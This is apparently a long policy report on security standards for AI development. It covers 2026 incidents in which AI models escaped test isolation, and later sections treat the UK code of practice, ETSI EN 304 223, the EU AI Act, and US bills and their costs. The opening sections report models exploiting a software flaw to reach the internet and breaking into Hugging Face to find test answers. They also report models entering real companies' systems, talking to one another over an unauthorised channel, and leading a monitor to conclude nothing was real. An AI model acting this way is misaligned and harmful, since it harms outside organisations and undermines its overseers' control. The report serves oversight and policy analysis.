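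OpenAI (2026) reported the first case on 21 July. Its test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in software that the environment relied on and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. In OpenAI's case the isolation failed, while the other companies' cases began with mistakes in setting up the tests.

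Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, and the company found a fourth in August. All four happened in test environments built by an outside firm, Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributes Meta's case to a configuration error. A person familiar with the case told CNN (2026) that some tests give models limited internet access to imitate real conditions, and that this one had a rare "issue in the setup". *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's model entered three companies' systems in May, again in a test run by Irregular. The fictional company in the test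 had the same name as a real one. The model stopped when it identified the companies as real.

A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations about internet access. Irregular has expertise in security. Its chief executive co-wrote RAND's report on weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, and its chief technology officer contributed to the SL5 draft. But containing a model so that it can't reach outsiders is a different job from protecting it from theft.

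In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed that everything they found was part of the exercise. But in September, Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had also dismissed good evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. In a simulation of the worst incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

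The correction affects what a standard should require. A checklist would be enough if a bad setting had been the whole cause, but if the model also tends to ignore signs that it has left the test, the environment needs several layers of protection and has to withstand active attempts to get out. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four cases. Isolation would not have helped in another case that year, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given an Anthropic model internet access for a test.

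The companies were also slow to notice. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026 and went undiscovered for about seven months. At OpenAI, one team saw signs of forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how serious it was. OpenAI later calculated that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

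### Protecting outsiders from the model

Most development guidance, including NIST's AI profile, aims to protect the development environment and what it contains. Some of it also protects outsiders from the model. For example, a rule that blocks outbound traffic stops a thief from sending out the weights and a model from reaching a stranger's server. But companies apply the strictest rules where they keep their most valuable assets, and a test machine may contain nothing of value, because the model runs on the developer's servers and the test machine only carries out its commands.

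The federal impact ratings cover only the harm from a leak, tampering or an outage. A test machine that holds only data about invented companies would rate low on all three, so it would get the weakest set of controls, even though a model running on it could harm people who have nothing to do with the test. A standard could fix this by adding a fourth rating for the harm the system could do to others if the model on it misbehaved.

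The SL5 draft doesn't yet fill the gap. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that a model might sabotage research or copy itself out, but leave measures specific to that threat to later versions. They expect these measures to overlap substantially with defences against states. An isolated network would make it much harder for a model to escape, but few test environments will have one soon, and the draft is meant only for models that a developer has decided need SL5.

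Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The table lists the main ones, with examples of how an assessor could check them.

| Practice for testers | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Allow no internet access by default, only a connection to the model itself, and verify this before each test | Try to reach an outside address from the test machine |
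| Have the model look for ways out beforehand, offline and under close supervision | Read the record of what it found and what staff fixed |
| Confirm that the task can be solved | Ask for a worked solution |
| State the limits as instructions, such as "do not access the internet" | Read the instructions |
| Monitor each run and end it if the model exceeds the limits | Stage a violation and time the response |

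OpenAI's figures support the practice on solvable tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face incident. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another through an unauthorised channel. Models seem more likely to look for an illegitimate way to finish a task when they have no legitimate one.

Most of these checks would take an engineer minutes or hours. Real-time monitoring costs more because another model usually has to review everything the first one does. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the worst of its incidents because the tested model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. An assessor should therefore confirm that a company has a monitor and test whether it works. OpenAI has set a useful limit for the most severe alerts by expecting staff to pause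 the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Strict isolation also makes some tests less realistic, which may lead a developer to underestimate its model's abilities and release it with too few safeguards. A standard should probably allow internet access for tests that need it, but only if the tester has shown that it can detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted limits.

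### The federal response

In October 2026, NIST's centre for testing advanced AI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published guidance on such incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that the practices are especially relevant to models that are unreleased or have reduced safeguards.

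The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach the operator's limits or safeguards. If an outsider tricks an agent with hidden text, as in an attack on the claims firm, the agencies don't treat it as primarily a control incident, because someone did instruct the agent. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The definition also includes actions outside computing, such as unauthorised payments. Near-misses have their own category, which should help companies learn from mistakes that did no damage.

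Many of the technical measures are familiar, and the agencies link them to outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. They include giving agents only the access they need, allowing connections only to approved addresses, and building a way to stop an agent quickly. The agencies link no outcome to another measure, giving agents instructions that state the limits of their task. It has no real equivalent in conventional security, because instructions can't protect an ordinary server. The agencies also advise developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Under that assumption, no single wrong setting should be enough to let a model escape.

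On 2 November NIST published IR 8621, its report on the May workshop about managing AI incidents. The report covers both attacks on AI systems and harm that AI systems cause through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. It lists future work, including resources to help model developers prepare and improvements to monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing. At the workshop, NIST had proposed separate projects for the two kinds of incident, one for cybersecurity and one for harm to national security and public safety. That division makes sense for a hospital with a faulty chatbot, but the summer's incidents belong in both projects because a malfunctioning model carried out a cyberattack. The report mainly records the views of the workshop's participants, who met two months before OpenAI disclosed the first case.

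Some members of Congress want federal requirements. After Meta's disclosure, a letter published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations, and described "misconfigurations" as unacceptable when so much was at stake. One congressman has sought to add containment rules to a pending federal bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

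Disclosure may be the easiest of the three to require. Irregular said it had notified the developers concerned in late July, but Google confirmed its incidents only on 18 September, after a newspaper reported them. California's law would probably not have required a report on most of the 2026 cases. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The October guidance recommends notifying the government of less serious incidents too, but companies don't have to follow it. Affected organisations often don't notice the intrusion themselves, so without disclosure they may never find out.

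## The British code of practice and the European Union's requirements

Britain and the European Union ask AI developers for much the same security work. Britain does so through a voluntary code, which has since become a European technical standard. The EU does so through a law that states the duty briefly, backs it with fines, and leaves the detail to standards that were not ready by the original deadline.

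### The 2023 guidelines

Britain's work towards its code of practice began in November 2023, when the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with CISA and agencies from many other countries. The NCSC is the government's technical authority on cyber security. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that contributed to the guidelines.

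The guidelines have four stages. In secure design, a company decides whether it needs AI, models the threats, and chooses between training a model, adapting one and renting access. NCSC wants it to treat a downloaded model as untrusted code by scanning the file and opening it in isolation. Secure development covers suppliers, an inventory of models, data and prompts, and "technical debt", the shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. In secure deployment, the company protects its weights against both copying and extraction through queries, computes hashes as soon as training ends, and releases nothing before a security evaluation. In operation and maintenance, it monitors inputs and outputs and treats a major update as a new version.

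Most of this is similar to the SSDF, because NCSC aligned the guidelines closely with it. SP 800-218A, the American counterpart, is more detailed but leaves the parties to divide responsibility for security between themselves. NCSC expects whoever supplies a component to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, since those users rarely know enough to judge the risks. The developer of the claims firm's base model would therefore have to fix weaknesses in the model or warn the firm about them.

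Each guideline describes what a company with good security practices already does, in sentences such as "You know where your assets reside". The guidelines don't identify a minimum set of measures, so a firm with a month to work on security can't tell whether to start with hashes or staff training. The NCSC acknowledges that secure design takes "significant resources" but gives no estimate.

### Thirteen principles, with a required core

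In May 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed a voluntary code based on the guidelines in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. The call received 123 responses, and 80% of those who answered the main question supported the plan. DSIT published the final text, *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), on 31 January 2025. It has 13 principles in five phases. DSIT added the last phase, on disposing of models and data, after the consultation.

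The principles contain 72 provisions. In the table, a provision counts as required if it has at least one "shall".

| Phase | Principles | Required | Only recommended | Example at the claims firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4: staff awareness, secure design, threats and risks, human responsibility | 18 | 8 | Give the model only the permissions it needs on other systems |
| Secure development | 5–9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 22 | 9 | Rerun security evaluations on the downloaded base model |
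| Secure deployment | 10: communication with users | 4 | 1 | Tell insurers how the service uses and stores their files |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12: updates, monitoring | 3 | 5 | Log what users and the system do |
| Secure end of life | 13: disposal | 2 | 0 | Delete the data and settings of a retired model |

"Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, as in formal standards. The code is voluntary, but DSIT expects any company that claims to follow it to meet every "shall". NIST's profile has no such minimum. An insurer that wrote the British code into its contract with the claims firm would therefore get 49 promises without drafting any of them.

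For nearly every principle, DSIT also names the parties mainly responsible. "Developers" create or adapt a model, "system operators" put it to use, and "data custodians" control the data. The claims firm is a developer because it fine-tunes a model, and also a system operator because it runs the service. An insurer that decides how the firm may use its claims files would be a data custodian.

Some of the 49 promises require little. The only provision that mentions model weights calls for "proportionate protections" where the weights could be confidential. Another requires system operators to apply controls to the risks they find, but lets them consider the cost and their own tolerance for risk. Some important work is only recommended, such as analysing the logs a company must keep and using independent testers. Retesting after a major update is also only recommended, though a separate requirement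 to test every released model probably covers most retuned versions.

DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security* (2025) describes changes to the code's wording. Publishing hashes of model components went from a recommendation to a requirement, which costs developers very little and helps everyone downstream. The ability to restore a known good version went from a requirement to a recommendation. DSIT cut back detailed provisions on testing because respondents found them too prescriptive and there was no agreed international method for red-teaming. It also reported making continuous monitoring of infrastructure a "shall", but the published code still has "should", so a company that relies on the code should go by the code's own text.

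Some respondents wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory immediately. DSIT declined, citing support for its plan, and chose to work towards an international standard instead.

### From code to standard

DSIT took the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a standards body whose members include companies from around the world. DSIT preferred ETSI because industry has a large role there, the process is usually fast, and the standards are free. ETSI published a first version in April 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* describes this version as having the same 13 principles and 72 items. In December 2025 ETSI adopted it as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it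 and withdraw any conflicting standard.

It took just over two years to get from the guidelines to a European Standard, which is quick for this kind of work. This was partly because little changed. Most provisions, including the vague ones, match the British code word for word. The standard has two companion documents, a guide with examples of how to carry out the provisions and a specification, TS 104 216, for assessing whether a system meets them. The specification could help the claims firm's insurers more than the standard does, because it gives an assessor a starting point.

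EN 304 223 remains voluntary. A customer, an insurer or a government buyer has to ask for it, as with NIST's documents.

### What Britain found out about cost

DSIT asked organisations whether the code would have financial or other effects on them, and asked for data. Of the 65 that answered, 62% expected such effects, 15% did not and 23% did not know. Very few supplied figures. Many mentioned staff capacity, and some doubted they could find people with the right skills. DSIT replied that it believes the cost of a successful attack outweighs the cost of good security. That is plausible for many companies, but DSIT offered no calculation, and the comparison leaves out how likely an attack is and how far the code would reduce that likelihood.

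DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) reports a later survey, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, in which 48 security providers estimated what a typical customer paid for 236 AI security services. About 35% of the services cost the customer nothing, and 37% cost £50,000 or more a year. Only 7% of services for ordinary software cost that much, and 39% cost less than £5,000.

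DSIT concluded that cost was less likely to be a significant barrier for smaller organisations because prices varied so widely, but the figures only weakly support this. A forty-person firm can use the free services, but if it needs even one of the expensive ones, that may cost about as much as a junior engineer. The survey doesn't show which provisions the free services cover, and it omits the customer's own staff time, which is probably the larger cost for most of the code. Both of the code's provisions on disposing of data and models are requirements, yet 27% of providers offered no services for this.

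Awareness is another problem. In the same survey, 92% of AI security providers knew of the code, but they have a commercial reason to know about it. In an earlier government survey of businesses that use AI, conducted in early 2024, 47% had no specific arrangements for AI-related risks and 14% had not considered cybersecurity for AI at all, according to IFF Research's *AI cyber security project showcase* (2025). That survey predates the code, so it can't show whether the code worked, but it does suggest that a voluntary document has to reach many companies that aren't looking for one.

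### Article 15 and high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" AI. This category covers AI that serves a safety function in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies to anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever they are based.

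For insurance, the list of high-risk uses covers assessing risk and setting prices for life and health policies, so sorting claims for private insurers is probably not on it. But if the American claims firm sorted disability claims for a European benefits agency, its system would very likely be high-risk.

Article 15 would then require the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. "Where appropriate", the developer must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. This list is close to NIST's. The article sensibly requires resilience rather than immunity, but the developer has to work out what level is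 appropriate, and the penalty for getting it wrong can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

For most of the listed uses, the developer does the conformity assessment itself. It compiles technical documentation, runs a quality management system (a set of written procedures for design, testing and correction) and signs a declaration. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor before sale. The EU therefore relies on self-declaration almost as much as the American attestation did, but it requires developers to document the evidence for their declaration and lets national authorities inspect it later.

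The act also requires the developer of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the developer needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, but under the wording adopted in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this exemption doesn't extend to general-purpose models. The rule should give the claims firm the contract it lacked with the developer of its base model, but that developer may not want to sign agreements with thousands of small firms that downloaded the model for free.

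### General-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

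A code of practice from July 2025 describes what "adequate" could mean. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, with comments from developers and others. Under its chapter on safety and security, a developer sets a written security goal naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include disloyal insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, which comes close to the third of RAND's five levels. The developer then carries out the measures listed in the code or shows that its alternatives achieve the same thing. The measures include encryption, staff vetting, outside security reviews, and a register of every device and location that holds the weights. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can download.

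The code is more demanding than California's law, because a developer can't satisfy it by promising "industry-leading protections". But it doesn't require protection against a leading intelligence service unless the developer includes one in its goal.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has the legal duty and must show in some other way that its protection is adequate. The European Union noted in its 2026 amendments that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, although developers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

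### Waiting for standards

A harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. The Commission asks a European standards body to write the standard, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, unless someone shows otherwise. A company may use a different method, but it then has to show that the method meets those requirements. This is rather like the safe harbours in American state law, except that the standard is written specifically for the legal duty.

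The Commission gave the work for the AI Act to two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. They missed their deadline of the end of April 2025. ETSI's EN 304 223 can't simply replace the missing cybersecurity standard because it doesn't carry the presumption of conformity, even though it is a European Standard and ETSI explains how its "developers" and "system operators" correspond to roles under the act. The claims firm could meet all 49 requirements and still have to argue that doing so achieves an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity under Article 15.

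The delay was expensive for companies that tried to be ready. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a developer needs many months to set up procedures, collect evidence and test. Without a standard, it had to interpret the law itself, perhaps with a consultant, and risk redoing the work when the standard appeared. Waiting was cheaper, but the developer risked being unprepared if the deadline was not postponed. The European Union conceded in its amending regulation that delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities had made the burden "heavier than expected" and threatened to raise costs significantly.

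In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay. The amendments became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) stresses that the amendments do not delay the duties on general-purpose models. The main security dates are now as follows.

| Duty | Original date | Date now in force | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | The Commission's AI Office |
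| Article 15 for the listed sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Mostly the developer, then public authorities |
| Article 15 for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Whoever already assesses the product, sometimes an outside body |

The new dates are fixed. The Commission had wanted to link them to the arrival of standards and other support, with these dates as the latest possible. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but if the standards are late again, only another amendment can postpone the dates. Under the regulation, the Commission should have the supporting documents ready "in due time", which is a weak guarantee given the earlier delays.

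Companies that had prepared for August 2026 gained nothing by being early, much like American suppliers when the software attestation disappeared. Selling early without full compliance even brings a small advantage, because a system on the market before its new date can stay there without additional duties as long as its design doesn't change significantly. It is unclear how this applies to a model that its developer retunes every three weeks. The exemption would last less than a month if each retuning counted as a significant change, but if none did, the model could eventually become very different from the original without ever having to meet Article 15.

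### One product under two security laws

Many AI products also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for software and connected devices. Its main duties start on 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 begins to apply to the listed uses. A company could easily have had to prove the security of one product twice.

The Cyber Resilience Act treats a high-risk AI system that meets its requirements as also meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The 2026 amendments repeat this rule in the AI Act, where AI developers are more likely to see it. The declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act must still demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so developers have to address threats such as data poisoning even though ordinary software doesn't face them. The rule therefore spares developers a second set of paperwork but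 little security work. It doesn't cover Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements.

The claims firm may not benefit, because the Cyber Resilience Act applies to products, and a service that customers reach only through a browser is mostly outside it. In that case, the firm would have to show compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act directly.

The amendments try to reduce duplication in two other ways. The Commission must request standards that cover the AI Act and the EU's product laws together, and by August 2027 it must identify where a product law already gives equal protection, so that the matching AI duties can be limited. Both measures should save money for makers of medical devices and similar products, but they depend on the Commission and the standards bodies finishing on time.

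### Why the cost estimates disagree

The best-known estimates of what the AI Act would cost date from 2021, three years before the law was final. Most of the numbers come from one study, which two consultancies and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, wrote for the Commission. They estimated how long each duty would take, priced that time, and applied the result to a typical AI system costing €170,000.

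| Estimate | What it covers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| About €29,300 a year | All the main requirements, for one system | The company does none of this work already |
| €6,000–7,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification | One system, in the Commission's own impact assessment | Careful companies do much of the work anyway; users pay separately for human oversight |
| €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | A quality management system for a whole company | The company starts without one |
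| €31 billion over five years | The European economy | The study's percentage overhead, applied to a forecast of AI investment |

The last figure comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology. The first row amounts to about 17% of the system's cost, and the center used that percentage to estimate the burden on the economy. It also warned that a small or medium-sized company with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000, almost exactly the highest price for a quality management system plus a year's upkeep. The center calculated that profits would fall by 40% at a company with €10 million in turnover.

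Researchers at CEPS objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that would otherwise do none of the work. They added that many companies already have a quality management system and would just need to extend it. These are fair corrections to the total for the whole economy, but they apply less to a start-up with one product and no such system. For that company, the €400,000 is close to what the Commission's own study implies.

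The estimates therefore differ mostly because they use different baselines. Estimates of what the law adds for a well-run company are small, while estimates of what an unprepared company must spend are large. The estimates for the Pentagon's contractor certification diverged for the same reason. The unit also matters, because a quality management system is a cost per company. A firm with fifty high-risk products can spread that cost over all of them, while the claims firm would have to recover it from one.

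The totals also depend on how many systems are high-risk. The Commission assumed between 5% and 15%. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, reviewed 106 real systems and classed 18% as high-risk. It couldn't classify another 40%, so the share in that sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Some of the 2026 amendments should lower the share by narrowing the definition, for instance by excluding AI that only serves convenience or efficiency in a product.

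None of these figures separates out the cost of cybersecurity. The largest item in the CEPS study, about €10,700 a year, was for robustness and accuracy, which included resistance to attack. The estimates also predate the duties on general-purpose models, so they do not cover the cost of protecting a frontier model's weights to the level in the European code. They are also forecasts, since the high-risk duties are still a year away and nobody has measured what a company spends to comply.

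The claims firm could find support for any cost estimate between about €9,000 and €400,000 for its one system. The 2026 amendments should lower the upper end. Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked companies may now simplify parts of the quality management system, an option that the original act gave only to firms with fewer than ten employees. The savings depend on guidelines that the Commission had yet to write when the amendments passed. The amendments change less for technical documentation, because the original act already let small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form. The new text extends that option to somewhat larger companies.

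## United States proposals of 2026 for frontier developers

Unlike the European Union, which passed its law first and is still waiting for many of the technical standards, the United States has plenty of guidance from NIST but no general federal law that makes frontier developers follow it. During 2026 the White House asked developers to volunteer for tests and audits, while members of Congress wrote bills with measures ranging from more voluntary guidance to daily fines and emergency shutdowns.

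Three bills bear most directly on secure development. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a House Science Committee text, would give NIST's testing centre a basis in law. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026; S. 5061), from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require developers to show new models to the National Security Agency (NSA). The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026; H.R. 9925) relies on outside audits. None had become law by early December. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

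| Proposal and status | NIST's task | Developers it covers | Who checks | Main limits on burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (issued June 2026) | Its centre, CAISSI, helps test models | Those that volunteer | Government testers | Developers may decline |
| White House Accord (signed 29 September) | None in the four layers of control | Six signatories | Auditors the companies hire | Voluntary; each company writes its own minimum |
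| AI Security and Innovation Act (text of 16 June, not enacted) | House the centre; develop voluntary standards | Those that volunteer for testing; anyone may use the standards | Nobody checks compliance, though the centre studies adoption | No regulatory power; consultation; five-year sunset |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (July, not enacted) | Host a risk board, keep a model registry, report violations | Providers of models that could pose serious risks | The NSA tests; the Attorney General enforces | Release needs no approval; seven days to cure |
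| FRONTIER Act (July, not enacted) | None | Developers above a computing threshold, in three tiers | Private auditors and, for the largest, licensed verifiers | Tiering; one national rule instead of some state laws |

### Voluntary tests and an eighteen-day shutdown

Executive Order 14409 invites developers to submit new models for cybersecurity tests before release. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, puts the window at up to 30 days before the planned release date. Because the tests cover a nearly finished model, they probably reveal little about who could copy its weights during training or whether anyone poisoned its data.

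Within days of the order, the government restricted access to two frontier models without relying on it. On 12 June the Department of Commerce invoked a rarely used power to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. A few trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI also limited access to its newest model on 26 June, after talks with the administration.

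This account comes from an August letter by five Democratic senators, which Senator Mark Warner's office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The senators accept that officials may have had a real concern, apparently a narrow jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards). They object that nobody outside the government could see what standard the models had failed or how a company could appeal. They also fear that customers will turn to Chinese models, and cite a Chinese lab whose share price roughly doubled after the suspension, though this evidence is suggestive at best.

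The episode gives developers a reason to want a written standard. If the claims firm had rented Fable 5 instead of downloading an open-weight model, its insurers might have had to sort claims by hand for eighteen days. An audit costs money, but a company can budget for one, whereas it can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The next step, also voluntary, was the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company sets up controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release, and ensures that the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the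 controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems they find.

The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. However, the text states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is considering this.

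In early December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The White House's list names SpaceX instead of xAI. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

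The companies hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will judge them against. An auditor could use that month to push for verifiable requirements, but a company could equally agree with its auditor on easy ones.

Under "minimum internal standards," each of the six companies would also set its own minimum. The companies have promised to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices, and NIST's existing lists would be an obvious starting point, though the four layers don't mention them. A larger gap for secure development is that the risks in Mascellino's account concern what a model might do, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and don't include theft of weights. A company might therefore satisfy the Accord even if most of its engineers could copy its best model.

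### Auditors without common criteria

Technology auditors, who have a commercial interest in the Accord, have criticised it. Desai (2026), writing in *Schellman CEO* as head of a firm that sells AI assurance, welcomes the promise of outside audits but objects that the Accord doesn't define who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One auditor might agree to a narrow scope, or might have helped design the controls it was judging, and customers would see only a favourable report.

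Desai's proposed remedies are minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, published methods, independent review of the auditors' own work, and reports that state what the auditor left out. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN addresses the same theme in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). He is fairly open about the motive, writing that rules would protect careful auditors "from being undercut" by those who don't do the work properly.

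A rule that only accredited firms can do this work would benefit established audit firms and could shut out small research groups that know more about models. Desai concedes part of this, saying that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, but neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

Still, the complaint is right on the main point. The Pentagon's assessors had 110 requirements to mark as met or not met, while an auditor under the Accord can check a company only against what that company wrote down. If one company's standard is that "access to weights is appropriately restricted" and another's is that no more than twenty named people can read them, both can pass, but only the second result is of much use to a customer. Accrediting the auditors wouldn't fix this without common criteria for the audits.

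Some criteria are starting to appear in the private market. The AICPA, the American accountants' association, and the company AIUC now offer a joint examination that combines the SOC 2 report used in ordinary security audits with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. If the claims firm released a new version every three weeks, it would release about four between tests. That is much better than the roughly 52 between the Pentagon's assessments, which take place every three years, but an insurer would still want the firm to run its own tests in between.

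Desai also warns against audits so expensive that smaller developers can't take part. The Accord places no requirements on them, but large customers tend to copy such requirements into their contracts, as large defence contractors did with the Pentagon's certification.

### A centre for voluntary standards

The Science Committee's AI Security and Innovation Act is the mildest of the three bills and the closest to NIST's usual work. It would have the Secretary of Commerce set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST, effectively a statutory version of the existing centre. The 16 June text leaves the bill number and sponsor blank.

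The centre would evaluate and improve defences against malicious model files, tampering, data leaks, prompt injection, extraction, jailbreaks and attacks through suppliers, a list close to NIST's taxonomy. It would help NIST's laboratories develop standards for testing frontier systems and for securing AI more generally, including data centres and hardware. It would also study whether developers were adopting the standards and what stopped them. NIST has rarely had good information on adoption and its obstacles, and the findings might include the compliance costs that its AI profile leaves out.

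Several provisions limit the burden on developers. Testing and adoption are voluntary, and the director gets no power to make or enforce rules. The director must consult AI developers before publishing any standard. Information that developers give the centre is exempt from freedom of information requests, and no federal, state or local government may use it to regulate the activity it describes.

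Under the last of these provisions, a developer that admits to the centre that forty engineers can copy its weights can expect useful advice, and California's attorney general couldn't use the admission against it. Developers would probably tell the centre more as a result. But a developer might also argue that a state couldn't use anything the developer had once told the centre, even if the state had learned of it independently. The text should address that case but doesn't.

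The consultation rule is also lopsided, because it lists developers and several government departments but no customers, independent researchers or people whose data the models hold. NIST would presumably ask for public comments, as it usually does. The claims firm is in principle a developer too, but its one security engineer seems unlikely to have as much influence as a frontier company's policy staff.

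The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. To compete for staff, the Secretary could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules. The section would expire five years after enactment. This would make Congress look at the results, but it could also leave developers following standards that nobody had the money to update.

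A standard from this centre would cost the claims firm nothing unless a customer required the firm to follow it. The centre could also test foreign models, and if the director published the results, they would help a firm choose a base model.

### Twenty-one days for the NSA

Warner's bill would give NIST much more to do. Within 90 days NIST would have to host an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. The board would include members chosen by NIST, Commerce, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury, as well as outside experts, some of them from AI companies. It would identify the capabilities that make a model a serious risk, and recommend cybersecurity measures for developers, ways to assess the risk from their own staff, and how much they should spend on safety and security research. Those recommendations could become a secure development standard for frontier AI, although the bill doesn't oblige anyone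 to follow them.

The bill's main requirement would be that providers give the NSA access to a frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before releasing it. The NSA would then share guidance that the provider could ignore. King & Spalding notes that the bill doesn't require the NSA to finish its tests before release, and that it has no provisions for unfinished tests or for settling disagreements over the results.

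A three-week wait need not delay release by three weeks, because a developer could do its own final checks at the same time. Handing over the weights could be a greater concern. RAND's framework for protecting weights recommends limiting the number of copies and the number of people with access, and the bill would create another copy, or at least another way to access one. The bill also provides for a test-bed where operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure can try models before release. Each additional user would make the weights a little harder to protect, even though the NSA is better than most at keeping secrets.

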